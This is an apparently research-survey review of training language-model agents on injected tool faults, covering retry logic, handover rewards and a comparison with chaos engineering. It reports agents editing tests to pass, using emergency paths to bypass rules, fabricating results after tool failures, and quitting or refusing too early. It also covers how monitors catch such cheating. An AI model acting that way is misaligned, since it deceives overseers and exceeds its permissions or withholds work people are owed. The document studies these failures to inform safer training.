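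*Agent-Reflex* reproduced NoisyAgent on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and tested it on five benchmarks without added noise. The average score rose from 40.2 to 43.4. But the score fell from 90.2 to 65.4 in one category of a function-calling benchmark that mainly measures whether a model formats its calls correctly. The cause is unclear because the reproduction has no matching training run without noise, and long training on customer-service tasks could have damaged the skill by itself. The reproduction also comes from a competing team. Trainers should still test basic tool use separately, because a good average can hide a loss this large.

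Success rates also don't measure effort. On retail tasks with working tools, NoisyAgent made slightly fewer tool calls than the untrained model, 6.7 per episode against 7.1, which gives no sign of constant double-checking. But it wrote 3,923 output tokens per episode, compared with 1,931 for the untrained model and 1,982 after training without noise. The researchers regard the longer answers as clearer communication, but they also cost more to generate.

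In Bench2Robust, the untrained model used about 88,000 tokens per task with working tools, and the trained model with its memory aid used 105,000. Most of the increase came from the aid, since the untrained model with the aid used 103,000.

Giving up too early would be the most serious form of overcaution. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues report that the share of training episodes in which the agent handed the case over rose from 23.7% before any tasks were unsolvable to 33.3% in the later phases. This rise doesn't necessarily mean the agent became overcautious. With a quarter of cases unsolvable, as in the last phase, an agent that still handed over 23.7% of solvable cases would reach 33.3% overall if it handed over 62% of unsolvable ones. The initial 23.7% is more worrying, though some customers' requests may call for a handover even when everything works.

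A direct test for overcaution would count false alarms. In Kraishan's tests, agents reported a problem in 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value and in 26.8% of runs without any injected fault. If fault training raised both rates by 10 points, detection would look better, but the agents would only have become more suspicious. A measure from signal detection theory converts each rate to a standard normal score and subtracts the second from the first. The result would be 0.84 before training and 0.83 after, so the agents would be no better at telling a wrong value from a right one.

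### When to stop retrying

An agent with no trace of general overcaution can still give up too soon if it expects too many persistent faults. Suppose a transient fault clears on each retry with a probability of 80%, and a persistent one never clears. If a share *s* of faults is persistent, the probability that a fault is persistent after *n* failed retries is, by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{persistent} \mid n) = \frac{s}{s + (1 - s) \times 0.2^{n}}$$

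In this example, half of the faults in training are persistent, but only 5% of those in deployment are.

| Failed retries | Probability of a persistent fault, training mix | Probability of a persistent fault, deployment mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 83% | 21% |
| 2 | 96% | 57% |
| 3 | 99% | 87% |

An agent that stops retrying once the probability exceeds 50% should stop after one failed retry in training and after two in deployment. If it keeps its training expectations in deployment, it stops after one, when the next retry still has a 63% chance of working. It then recovers from 76% of all faults by retrying, compared with 91% if it had retried once more.

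Language-model agents don't do this calculation explicitly, but reinforcement learning favors the number of retries that earned the most reward in training, which leads to much the same habit. The 50% threshold is also arbitrary. The agent should keep going well past it if a retry has almost no downside, and stop much sooner if each retry might charge a customer again.

An agent with memory corrects the wrong expectation only slowly. Each failed retry multiplies the odds of a persistent fault by five, and the odds in the training mix are 19 times those in deployment, so the wrong expectation has the same effect as about 1.8 failed retries. A robot can gather enough evidence over hundreds of steps to make that effect irrelevant, but an agent facing a broken tool may get only two or three observations before it has to decide.

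Training can also make an agent retry too often. Suppose only 5% of faults in training are persistent, but 40% are in deployment. After one failed retry, the probability that the fault is persistent is 77%, but the agent still acts as if it were 21%. It tries again, with about an 18% chance of success. Bench2Robust could encourage such retries when credentials have expired, because its random authorization errors clear when the agent repeats the call.

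An agent trained to expect silent faults can become overcautious in the same way. If verifying a result with a second call takes one unit of effort and acting on a wrong value wastes ten, checking is worthwhile when more than 10% of results are wrong. In Bench2Robust, 14% of calls return a corrupted result, so an agent trained there would be right to check every result during training. If 1% of results are wrong in deployment, the same habit doubles the number of calls for little benefit.

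### Injected and measured fault rates

How far off these expectations are depends on how often real tools fail. *Agent-Reflex* provides one of the few measurements, reporting that 13.8% of the tool results in its benchmark runs were errors. Many of those benchmarks connect agents to tool servers or shared workspaces.

Bench2Robust disturbs 40% of calls, nearly three times the 13.8% error rate. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues describe this setting as a severe stress test and "not an estimate of real API failure rates". The 13.8% includes only errors that the agent could see, while the 40% is made up of 26 points of explicit errors and 14 points of silent faults. Counting only explicit errors, Bench2Robust's rate is about twice as high. How often real tools fail silently remains unknown.

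*Agent-Reflex* gives recovery advice for each of its eight error families. The last column shows whether, according to that advice, repeating the same call can work.

| Family | Share of recorded errors | Can an unchanged retry work? |
|---|---|---|
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | Yes, after a pause |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | No |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Yes, after checking whether the first call took effect |
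| Missing resource | 10.5% | No, the agent should check the identifier |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | No, the agent should correct the call |
| Unspecified exception | 8.3% | Depends on the details |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | Yes, after waiting |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Usually |

About 39% of the recorded errors belong to families in which an unchanged retry is pointless, far more than the 5% in the retry example, so an agent in this kind of setting should give up on plain retries sooner. But the families differ too much for a single expectation to make sense for all errors. An agent should usually try again after a "503" from an overloaded server, but usually not after a "403" for missing permission.

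The agents may have caused some of the errors. An invalid argument is often the agent's own mistake, and so is a missing resource if the agent invented the identifier. Without those two families the rate would be about 11%, though one error can count in several families, so the exact figure is uncertain. Retries also inflate the count, since an agent that calls a dead server five times produces five errors from one outage. Benchmark services may be more or less reliable than the ones a company pays for. The 13.8% is therefore a rough guide to how often an agent receives an error message, and probably too high as an estimate of how often tools break by themselves.

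The injector replaces 20% of tool results with errors, split evenly among eight families, so each family makes up 12.5% of the injected errors. Network errors are therefore about 40 times as common among the injected faults as among the recorded ones, and server errors are just over a third as common. The distortion is small for the decision whether to retry, because three of the eight families rule out an unchanged retry, which makes 37.5% of injected faults against 39% of recorded ones. This close match is a coincidence, since dividing the errors into families differently would have changed the injected share.

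*Agent-Reflex* also keeps a disturbed task only if the researchers can verify that a recovery exists, which probably matters more for the agent's expectations. This filter avoids wasting training on hopeless cases, but it also gives the agent no reason to expect them.

### Remedies for wrong expectations

The simplest safeguard is to leave some training attempts undisturbed. NoisyAgent and Bench2Robust do this with at least half of theirs, and *Agent-Reflex* disturbs only two of every eight attempts in its reinforcement learning stage. Its researchers tried other shares and found little difference, but they don't give figures or list the shares they tried.

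Undisturbed attempts help the agent learn its tasks and teach it that tools usually work, but they do less to shape what it expects after a fault. In a mix based on Bench2Robust where half the attempts are undisturbed, the average fault rate across all attempts is at most 20%. But after the first injected fault, the agent can tell that it is in a disturbed attempt, where the fault rate for later calls is 40%. Adding undisturbed attempts also doesn't change the share of faults that are persistent, so an agent trained on the mix in the retry example would still give up one retry too early.

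A final training phase at realistic fault rates addresses this problem. The trainer first uses frequent and severe faults to teach recovery, then moves to the rates and durations expected in deployment, much as self-paced learning settles on its target. Bench2Robust instead ends on its hardest mix, so its last episodes are its least realistic. The risk of a realistic phase is that rare faults nearly disappear and the agent may forget what it learned earlier. For example, 5,000 episodes of ten calls each at a 5% fault rate produce about 2,500 faults. If 5% of those are persistent, the agent sees 125 persistent faults, or about six for each of 20 tools.

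A trainer can avoid the shortage by keeping persistent faults common but giving them less weight in the updates. In the retry example, attempts with a persistent fault would get a weight of 0.1 and those with a transient fault a weight of 1.9, making the effective mix 5% persistent and 95% transient. DORAEMON uses the same reweighting to estimate success rates. But the heavily weighted attempts dominate the updates and make them noisier. Both remedies also depend on a good estimate of the deployment mix, and the measurement above is quite uncertain.

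The trainer can also put fault statistics in the agent's prompt, where anyone can change them without retraining. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of their memory aid separately on the untrained model, using all 1,339 shop tasks with faults. "Fixed" recovery estimates never changed during the test, and "updated" estimates changed after every episode.

| Content of the prompt | Completed, fixed estimates | Completed, updated estimates |
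|---|---|---|
| No aid | 23.2% | not applicable |
| Recovery statistics only | 24.9% | not reported |
| Rules and substitute tools, with neutral statistics | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Everything | 37.8% | 41.6% |

The statistics alone added 1.7 points, about one standard error. The rules and the list of substitutes produced most of the improvement, and the statistics helped mainly when combined with them. The test also favored the statistics, since the same injector produced both the faults used to estimate them and the faults in the test. In deployment, estimates from simulated faults would initially be wrong.

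Updating the estimates seems to solve much of that problem. An agent that started with neutral estimates reached 40.8%, almost as much as with estimates from training, so the starting estimates hardly matter if the agent can track its results. But someone still has to check whether each task succeeded.

A simpler statistic would avoid the problem for explicit faults. The software around the agent can use ordinary logs to count how often a repeated call works after a given error from a given tool. The agent could then see in its prompt that 95 of this tool's last 100 timeouts cleared within a few retries, which is the number it lacks in the retry example. Ordinary logs don't record silent faults this way. On episodes with wrong values, the memory aid was associated with lower completion (29.2% against 33.8% without it), though a difference that small could be chance.

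## What do agents learn to do when tools fail badly or for good?

An agent whose tool has failed can keep trying, find another way to finish the task, or stop and report the problem. The right choice depends on whether the fault will clear, whether another permitted route exists, and how much harm a wrong attempt could do. What the agent learns to do depends on the reward. If it is rewarded only for finishing tasks, it gets nothing for stopping, even when stopping is correct, and has a reason to try anything that might work. Success rates don't distinguish between these habits, so identifying them requires counts of retries, handovers and broken rules.

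### Persistence

An agent should retry a failed call when the fault will probably clear and a second call can't do damage, such as charging a customer twice. Rewarding finished tasks teaches this without any special design, since an agent that quits after a temporary error earns nothing.

The clearest measurement comes from ToolRL-DR, which Zhou and colleagues trained on disturbed examples without any runtime errors. They sorted failures on tasks with a runtime error into two groups. In one, the model made a wrong call after the error. In the other, it made no further call and often told the user to try again later. Across 1,194 tests, the model trained on clean examples failed 808 times and ToolRL-DR failed 702 times. The share of failures with no further call fell from 47.0% to 34.2%, or from about 380 failures to 240. The share with a wrong call rose from 53.0% to 65.8%, but the count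 rose only from about 430 to 460, so the larger share mostly reflects the drop in failures with no further call.

| Response after the error | Trained on clean examples | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No further call | 380 | 240 |

ToolRL-DR gave up 140 fewer times, made 106 more correct calls and made 34 more wrong ones. If the extra retries explain the whole change, about three quarters of them succeeded, which is higher than the model's 64% accuracy on tasks without errors. The counts fit Zhou and colleagues' explanation that the model retries more persistently. This benchmark can't test whether the model would persist too long, because the error always clears after the first call.

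In Bench2Robust, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues found that their untrained model took 11.9 steps per episode with working tools but only 10.3 with faults, which suggests that it tended to stop early. Under faults, the memory aid raised this to 12.8 steps, and adding training raised it to 13.4. When the agent also had the extra tools, the trained model took 11.7 steps, compared with 12.5 for the untrained model with the aid, and completed slightly more tasks. So training did not simply teach the agent to keep going, though these figures come from a single test run.

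Without the penalty on abrupt policy change, Bench2Robust's training collapsed into repeated calls. A breakdown of training is a more likely explanation than excessive persistence, because the team's reward is zero for any episode with four identical calls. If the same reward applied in that run, the agent can't have gained reward by looping.

For comparison, Kraishan counted repeated calls by agents with no fault training. After a fault, between 12.5% and 22.2% of runs contained at least three consecutive calls to one tool, depending on the kind of fault, but only 0.8% to 1.8% contained three identical calls. The 12.5% figure was for missing tools, where repeating the call is least useful. Most of these agents were varying their requests, which is often sensible, so a trainer should count identical repeats separately. The prompt had also told the agents to keep working if a tool misbehaved,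 so some of this persistence came from the instructions.

Agents that retry a failing call are often honest about the failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents that repeated a failing call three or more times invented an answer in 7.0% of cases and admitted failure in 82.2%. The honesty probably comes from noticing the fault, not from retrying. An agent retries because it has noticed that something is wrong, which also makes it less likely to pass off bad data as an answer.

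### Stopping and handing over

An agent should stop when no permitted route remains, or when the likely gain from another attempt doesn't justify the effort. Most current agents do this poorly. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 impossible tasks by running several models on solvable tasks and removing the tools that every successful attempt had used. They told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. The share of tasks that models wrongly attempted ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Splitting the work between a planning agent and an executing agent cut the average share from 54.6% to 17.5%.

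These rates measure only one kind of error, so a model that declared every task impossible would score a perfect 0%. The missing tools were also absent from the list the agent saw at the start, which makes the problem easier to spot than a tool that fails halfway through. On the benchmark with the longest conversations, two of the Qwen models and two others went ahead more than 90% of the time.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines whether agents know when not to act, cites a benchmark in which frontier models scored only 37 to 45% at recognizing unsolvable tool tasks. It also cites Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's argument that evaluations counting only completed tasks bias agents towards compliance.

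Training might correct this, but the reward in Bench2Robust can't have taught the agent to stop correctly, even though the share of episodes that the agent handed over rose from 23.7% to 33.3% once training included unsolvable ones. The reward gives the same partial credit for an unfinished task, up to 0.3 points for the share of required actions done, whether the agent stops or keeps trying.

Suppose an unsolvable task has four required actions and the agent completes one before it is blocked. If it then hands the task over, it earns 0.075. If it first spends ten more turns on different futile calls, it earns the same, because the deduction for long episodes applies only to finished tasks. Only repeating identical calls reduces the reward. The reward therefore discourages loops but doesn't favor a correct handover over a long, pointless search.

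Comparing attempts further discourages the agent from stopping. Bench2Robust compares the scores of all 16 attempts at a task, eight of which have working tools. Suppose five of those eight succeed and earn 1 point each, while the other eleven attempts, including eight unsolvable ones, earn 0.075 each. The mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each unsolvable attempt gets an advantage of −0.67. Training then makes the actions in that attempt less likely, including the correct handover.

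The handover rate can rise for other reasons. The agent's prompt told it to hand over after exhausting retries and alternatives, an instruction that applies in unsolvable episodes. An untrained model with the same prompt might also have handed over more often, but the team did not test this. The rise may also include needless handovers. If the 33.3% covers all attempts, including those with working tools, then unsolvable episodes were at most an eighth of the total, and they could explain the increase alone only if the agent handed over practically every one. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues present the two figures as a diagnostic of the curriculum and say they haven't established that the agent learned to abstain.

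The team's worry that rewarding the agent for stopping would make it quit too soon is reasonable. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies language-model reasoning without tools, gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1 to any attempt that ends in abstention, and the designer adjusts that reward to control how often the model abstains. If a finished task earns 1 and a handover earns *r*, the agent gains from trying only when its chance of success exceeds *r*. The untrained Bench2Robust model completes about 20% of tasks with faults and the original tools. If *r* were 0.3, and ignoring partial credit, it would earn more by handing over every task immediately.

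A trainer who controls the faults can tell which episodes are unsolvable, and can avoid this by rewarding the agent for stopping only in those episodes. Suppose a quarter of episodes are unsolvable, a correct stop earns 0.5, and the agent completes 20% of the solvable ones.

| Strategy | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|
| Hand over every task at once | 0.125 |
| Never hand over | 0.150 |
| Try first, and hand over only when every route is closed | 0.275 |

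The strategy in the last row scores highest whenever a correct stop earns any positive credit, but the agent still has to learn it. If a correct stop earned 1 point, handing over every task would score 0.25 and never handing over would score 0.15, so a weak agent might settle on quitting before it had learned to recover. The credit should therefore start small or depend on the agent having tried the available tools.

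Rewarding a behavior regardless of its result can lead an agent to overuse it. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to judge long answers with the help of tools, and rewarded it for choosing the right tools as well as for judging correctly. When the researchers gave the tool reward even for wrong judgments, the model called tools excessively. When they removed the tool reward, it judged answers without looking anything up.

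### Workarounds inside and outside permission

A legitimate switch and a forbidden shortcut both get the agent past an obstacle, but only the shortcut bypasses one that someone put there on purpose. If an online shop's product lookup is down, the agent can search by name instead, with a tool it is allowed to use. If a payment still needs a second signature, sending it through an emergency channel defeats the purpose of requiring the signature.

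Fault training can blur this distinction. One of the errors Bench2Robust injects is a "403 Forbidden" response that clears when the agent repeats the call, so an agent that learns to push past refusals will do well in training. In a company's systems, the same response usually means somebody has decided the agent shouldn't have access. It is still unknown whether agents trained this way would also push past real refusals, and the experiments on rule-breaking so far have used models without deliberate fault training.

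*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures rule-breaking in programming. It alters the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. Agents are told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so they can pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that gives special answers to the test inputs. On one set of large software tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases. When only one test value was altered, it cheated in 76% of cases on those tasks but in 2.9% on short programming puzzles.

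Failure itself seems to encourage cheating. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each, raised the average cheating rate on the large tasks from 33% to 38%, though it also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Cheating also depended on the prompt's wording. On the short puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain flawed tests.

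Agents behave similarly in office work. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 12 open models in simulated organizations and gave them tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule in an internal document. The approvers were away, so an agent that followed the rule had to leave the task partly done and report back. In half of the runs, the researchers told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work whenever it stopped early. This raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6%. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the rates were 4.7% without this pressure and 8.5% with it.

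Few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In 98.3% of violations by persistent agents, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning in 87. The most common violation was using an exception path meant for emergencies after the normal path was blocked. Violation rates differed far more between models than between the two conditions. With persistence, they ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so persistence alone isn't enough to make an agent break rules.

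*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by the same researchers, tested four models on three system-administration tasks. Similar instructions to persist doubled the overall violation rate, from 29.2% to 58.3%. The three open models broke rules in 68.8% of runs with these instructions, but the rate fell to 41.7% when a simulated user kept asking the agent to justify its actions. A user who told the agent to carry on because they trusted it made little difference.

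*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes how such violations develop within an episode. Agents rarely defy a rule at once. After repeated obstacles, they begin to treat it as negotiable for the sake of the user's goal. Without cues of urgency, agents that reached the same dead end gave a justified refusal. This account comes from a reading of selected cases, but it fits the *ImpossibleBench* result that repeated failure increases cheating.

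An agent can also pretend to have finished. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents whose tools or files had failed sometimes substituted another source without saying so, or created a fake file. They then answered confidently, even though their logs recorded that they had found nothing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that this depends heavily on the message the tool returns. Agents invented a value at most 1.2% of the time after a timeout or a server error, under any prompt. When the tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, they invented one in 30% to 47% of cases. Testing agents only with explicit faults would therefore miss most of this behavior.

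Developers have reported similar behavior outside these experiments. According to the two papers by Lee and colleagues, OpenAI's 2026 incident reports describe agents in internal evaluations that got around technical restrictions and acted on outside systems without permission. Lee and colleagues attribute the incidents to goals that were impossible under the rules, combined with persistence over long tasks. *Unfinished-Bench* adds that agents trained to be persistent rarely abandoned their tasks and increasingly used forbidden methods when they couldn't solve them.

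Neither paper links the incidents to training on tool faults, and Lee and colleagues decline to equate persistence learned in training with the persistence they induced by prompting. Fault training and these incidents share one feature, pressure to finish despite obstacles. The experiments with fault curricula can't settle whether that pressure is enough to cause such incidents, because they report success and effort but don't count broken rules separately. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues come closest, remarking that training for persistence could lead to excessive retrying against real services.

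### Does a success-only gate reward whatever gets through?

When faults are extremely severe, a performance gate based on success alone can select for forbidden shortcuts. As faults get worse, permitted routes succeed less often, so shortcuts make up a growing share of successes. Suppose the injector closes every permitted route in 45% of episodes, and two agents both finish the other 55%. One hands over all the blocked episodes, while the other takes a forbidden shortcut in a quarter of them, which raises its success rate to 66%. With a gate at 60%, only the agent that breaks rules advances. If the next stage blocks 60% of episodes and that agent takes shortcuts at the same rate, they rise from 17% of its successes to 27%.

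The learning algorithm, GRPO, makes the problem worse by giving rare successes more weight. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds and the rest fail, the success gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for each success in a group where half succeed. A single success achieved by forbidden means on an otherwise impossible task therefore has almost four times the effect of an ordinary one.

This can happen only if the training environment contains a shortcut, the verifier accepts its result, and the agent sometimes tries it. The studies of impossible tasks leave little doubt that many agents will try. The other two conditions depend on the environment. In Bench2Robust's simulated shop, a blocked tool stays blocked whatever the agent does, and unsolvable episodes can't pass the verifier, so a shortcut would earn no reward. A coding agent that can edit its own tests, however, may be able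 to make them pass without solving the task.

People usually reply that a careful designer can prevent all this with solvability checks, credit for stopping and penalties for forbidden actions, each of which helps with a different part of the problem.

If every training task has a permitted solution, the agent never gets a task it can complete only by cheating. *Agent-Reflex* keeps only the disturbed tasks with a verified recovery. Automatic checks make mistakes, though. When Cheng and colleagues had people review 283 of their supposedly impossible tasks, about 6% turned out to be possible or doubtful. The reverse mistake matters more when screening training tasks, because an impossible task that passes as solvable rewards only cheating. Checks also don't help when a task has a permitted solution but cheating is easier. And if the trainer removes every unsolvable task, the agent gets no practice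 at stopping when a task can't be done.

Credit for stopping gives the agent a reason to report honestly, and that credit can count in the gate as well as the reward. If the gate in the example also counted correct handovers as successes, both agents would score 100%, and the one that breaks rules would lose its advantage. If the gate also stopped counting shortcuts, the honest agent would still score 100% and the rule-breaking agent would score 89%. The gate in Bench2Robust's fourth phase checks how often the agent hands over unsolvable cases, but the reward gives no credit for doing so.

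The evidence for this remedy is mixed, and it comes from changing prompts and options at test time. The option to flag a human worked very well for two OpenAI models and poorly for Claude Opus 4.1. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents could stop and report in every run, but persistent ones still broke the documented rule 43.6% of the time, so being able to stop is clearly not enough by itself. None of these studies rewarded an agent for correct stops during training and then tested it on impossible tasks.

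**Penalties** depend on detection. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors of the agents' transcripts. The monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheating on short puzzles but only 42 to 65% on large software tasks. If a shortcut earns 1 point when nobody notices it and costs *P* points when the monitor catches it, with probability *d*, it stops paying on average once

$$P > \frac{1-d}{d}$$

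At a detection rate of 42%, the penalty would have to exceed 1.4 points, which is easy to set. The harder problem is that training responds to individual attempts. Shortcuts that the monitor misses still earn the full reward, so a penalty could teach the agent to cheat in less visible ways.

Checking the final state of the environment is more reliable where the designer knows in advance what must not change. *Unfinished-Bench* marks a protected item in each task, such as a payment awaiting approval, and checks the tool logs and server records to see whether the agent touched it. It also includes tasks in which the same action is allowed, to catch agents that have become too cautious to act. A fault curriculum could likewise log every call to a protected resource and not count any episode containing one as a success.

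On balance, the concern is well founded for environments with real shortcuts and a verifier that checks only the result. It doesn't apply to the simulated shop, and no direct evidence yet shows that a fault curriculum has made an agent more likely to break rules. The reply is sound as a design, but its parts have only been tested separately and mostly without training. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same blocked tools with a forbidden shortcut available. One copy would pass gates on success alone, while the other would also get credit for correct stops and lose its reward if it touched protected items. Evaluating both on *Unfinished-Bench* without further training would show whether the first had learned to break rules more often and whether the second had become too quick to stop.

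## How does chaos engineering widen faults in live systems?

Chaos engineering means deliberately breaking parts of a running system to check that its users hardly notice. Engineers developed it for large online services, where one request can pass through dozens of programs on different machines and nobody can foresee every way those programs might fail together. As in ADR, engineers start small and go further only after a satisfactory measurement. But they usually go further by exposing more people to the fault, and the system doesn't learn from the experience as an agent in training does.

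Netflix's Chaos Monkey, an early tool, switches off randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that it succeeded so well that all Netflix engineers now design their services to survive the loss of a machine. *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix* (Hochstein, 2018) recalls that a companion tool, Latency Monkey, proved too dangerous. Netflix then built Failure Injection Testing (FIT), which can make calls between two services fail for a single customer account.

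### The experiment

The *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a public statement of the method, sets out four steps:

1. Define a steady state, a measurable output that shows the system is behaving normally.
2. Assume that this output will stay the same in a control group and an experimental group.
3. Introduce a realistic fault, such as a crashed server, in the experimental group.
4. Look for a difference between the two groups.

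Netflix's main measure is the number of videos that users start each second. Basiri and colleagues prefer it to internal measures such as processor load, which can rise without any viewer noticing. The number follows a regular daily pattern, so the end of the evening peak could look like damage in a simple before-and-after comparison. A control group running at the same time removes that problem.

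Supporters of chaos engineering disagree about where to run experiments. The *Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly favor live traffic, because a test copy never matches the real system exactly. Adrian (2023) explains in *Engineering Resilience* that Amazon's product-search team experiments on live traffic but has a rule to avoid doing so when there is an alternative.

### From a test environment to a region

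Suppose engineers want to know whether people can still watch videos when the bookmarks service fails. This service records where each viewer stopped, so without it, videos should start from the beginning.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to explain Netflix's automated platform. The service that calls bookmarks runs on 180 servers. The platform creates two copies of it with two servers each and sends a different random 1% of users to each copy. Calls to bookmarks fail for one group, and the other is the control. Both groups use new, equally small clusters, so they differ only in the fault.

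Engineers would start below 1%. O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering*, a book by Netflix engineers, recommends a dry run in a test environment, followed by gradually larger live experiments. Kolton Andrus, who built FIT, told InfoQ that he would start with one user, move to 0.1% of live traffic and eventually aim for 100%. The table combines these separate descriptions to illustrate the method and doesn't record any one experiment.

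| Step | Who meets the fault | Condition for the next step | Abort rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Simulated users | Videos start from the beginning | An engineer stops the test by hand |
| One account | One user of the live service | Videos start from the beginning | An engineer stops the test by hand |
| Small and spread out | 0.1% of traffic, across all servers | Affected users start as many videos as the control group | 5% of affected requests fail |
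| Small and concentrated | 1% of users, on two separate servers | Statistical tests find no significant harm | Software detects excessive harm and stops the test |

The steps have to grow partly because small experiments miss small problems. If each group would normally start 1,000 videos during the test, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.5%, so a drop of less than about 9% could be chance. With 10,000 starts per group, the standard error is 1.4%, and a drop of 3% is detectable. Even then, a fault that stops every video on a television model that accounts for 0.5% of starts would go unnoticed. Basiri and colleagues could have included more users of rare devices, but were reluctant to expose a larger share of those users to harm.

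All the platform's simultaneous experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. Netflix tests the loss of a whole region in a separate monthly exercise called Chaos Kong, which leaves the region's servers running but redirects all their users to the other two regions. The hypothesis is that video starts will barely change. If the three regions carry equal traffic, the load on each of the other two rises by half. This extra load puts every Netflix user at some risk, including those already in the other two regions. The obvious way to abort is to send the traffic back.

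### Stopping an experiment

An abort rule needs fresh data, but Netflix's usual monitoring data is about five minutes old, so the platform runs a separate program that reports successful and failed video starts every second. This automatic check is cruder than the final statistical analysis. The team also had to raise the check's error threshold substantially, because one faulty device that keeps retrying can inflate the error count of its whole group. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are at work and can respond.

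AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets engineers set abort rules, called stop conditions, in its fault injection service. The engineer defines the system's steady state, for example by latency or number of retries, and sets an alarm for when that measure becomes unacceptable. If the alarm goes off, the service ends the experiment, and nobody can resume it. Engineers can also choose to run an experiment without a stop condition.

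Amazon's search team uses an error budget, which is the number of failures a service can have before it misses its reliability target. A target of 99.99% leaves a budget of 0.01%, so a service with a million requests a day can fail 2,800 requests in 28 days. A one-hour experiment that made every request fail for 1% of traffic would cause about 417 failures, or 15% of the budget. On all traffic, it would use up the budget in four minutes. Adrian describes experiments that stop automatically when the budget runs out or when the service starts using it at a different rate. The team doesn't schedule experiments for a service that has used up its budget.

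These rules limit harm but don't rule it out. The O'Reilly book reports that some Netflix experiments meant for a small percentage of users caused cascading failures that affected more users, and the engineers had to make an emergency stop.

### What an experiment can reveal

In one Netflix experiment, engineers added about 900 milliseconds to calls from one service to another. Each server sets aside a limited number of threads for such calls, ten by default, and each thread handles one call at a time. If a call normally takes 50 milliseconds, ten threads can handle 200 calls a second. With the added delay, they can handle only about 10. The server rejected the excess calls and for a while served default content to everyone. The timeout was too long for the number of threads, and the solution was to shorten it.

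The platform sets delays relative to the timeout. One type of experiment adds a delay just short of it, and another exceeds the longest configured timeout by 5%, so a one-second timeout leads to a delay of 1.05 seconds. Together they test the system on either side of the point where a slow service becomes a failed one. ADR would approach that point in small steps, without being given its location in advance.

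### Chaos engineering and ADR compared

| | Chaos engineering | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A test environment, then very few users | One simulated environment that matches the robot |
| What grows | Mainly the share of users who meet the fault | The range of a parameter, and so the difficulty |
| Measure | Difference from a control group | Successes at the edge of the range, against fixed thresholds |
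| Retreat | Stop the experiment | Move the bound inward by one step |
| Response to a weakness | Engineers repair the system | Training changes the policy |
| Cost of a failure | Customers lose service | Computing time |

The blast radius is the share of users, traffic or machines that a deliberate fault can affect. Limiting it reduces the number of people harmed, but can also change how hard the fault is to survive. If a fault affects 0.1% of traffic spread across all servers, at most one in a thousand requests to each server fails. If it instead affects 1% of users who share two servers, those two handle every failing call. That can trigger a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a service after too many failures. Few people are harmed in the second case, but the test is much more severe for each of the two servers.

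Chaos engineers sometimes widen the faults themselves. AWS recommends adding resources and types of fault to experiments as a system gets more resilient. The most advanced level of practice in the O'Reilly book is closest to ADR. Its experiments automatically change their scope and impact to find the points where the system's behavior shifts, but their purpose is still to produce information.

The two methods also call for different kinds of test. In a good chaos experiment, the engineers expect the system to pass. If they know that a fault will cause an outage, they should fix the weakness first, according to the O'Reilly book. Netflix's experiment generator accordingly doesn't make calls to a service fail if they have no fallback, and it doesn't repeat a failed experiment until a person has looked at the result. An agent in training learns most from tasks it fails about half the time, so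 a trainer who followed the chaos engineers' rule would leave out the most useful practice.

### Lessons for agent training

Several fault-training methods compare the same model's attempts with and without faults. That comparison can't show whether fault training has damaged a basic skill, because the damage would affect both kinds of attempt. A closer equivalent of Netflix's control group is a second copy of the model, trained for just as long on working tools. Training one could have shown whether noise caused the 25-point drop in function-call formatting when *Agent-Reflex* reproduced NoisyAgent.

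A control model would also allow an abort rule, under which the trainer returns to an earlier checkpoint and lowers the fault rate if the fault-trained model falls more than 5 points behind the control on tasks with working tools. With 500 test attempts per model and success rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so two equally good models would trigger the rule in about 6% of checks. Requiring two bad checks in a row would cut false alarms to about 0.3% and allow for the brief dip in scores that NoisyAgent showed when noise first appeared.

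Regularly repeating experiments is also useful in agent training. Amazon's search team flags any experiment that hasn't succeeded in the past 30 days, because the system may have changed since then. A model changes with every training update, so an agent that handled expired credentials a thousand updates ago may not handle them now. Scheduled retests would show when a gated curriculum should go back to an earlier stage.

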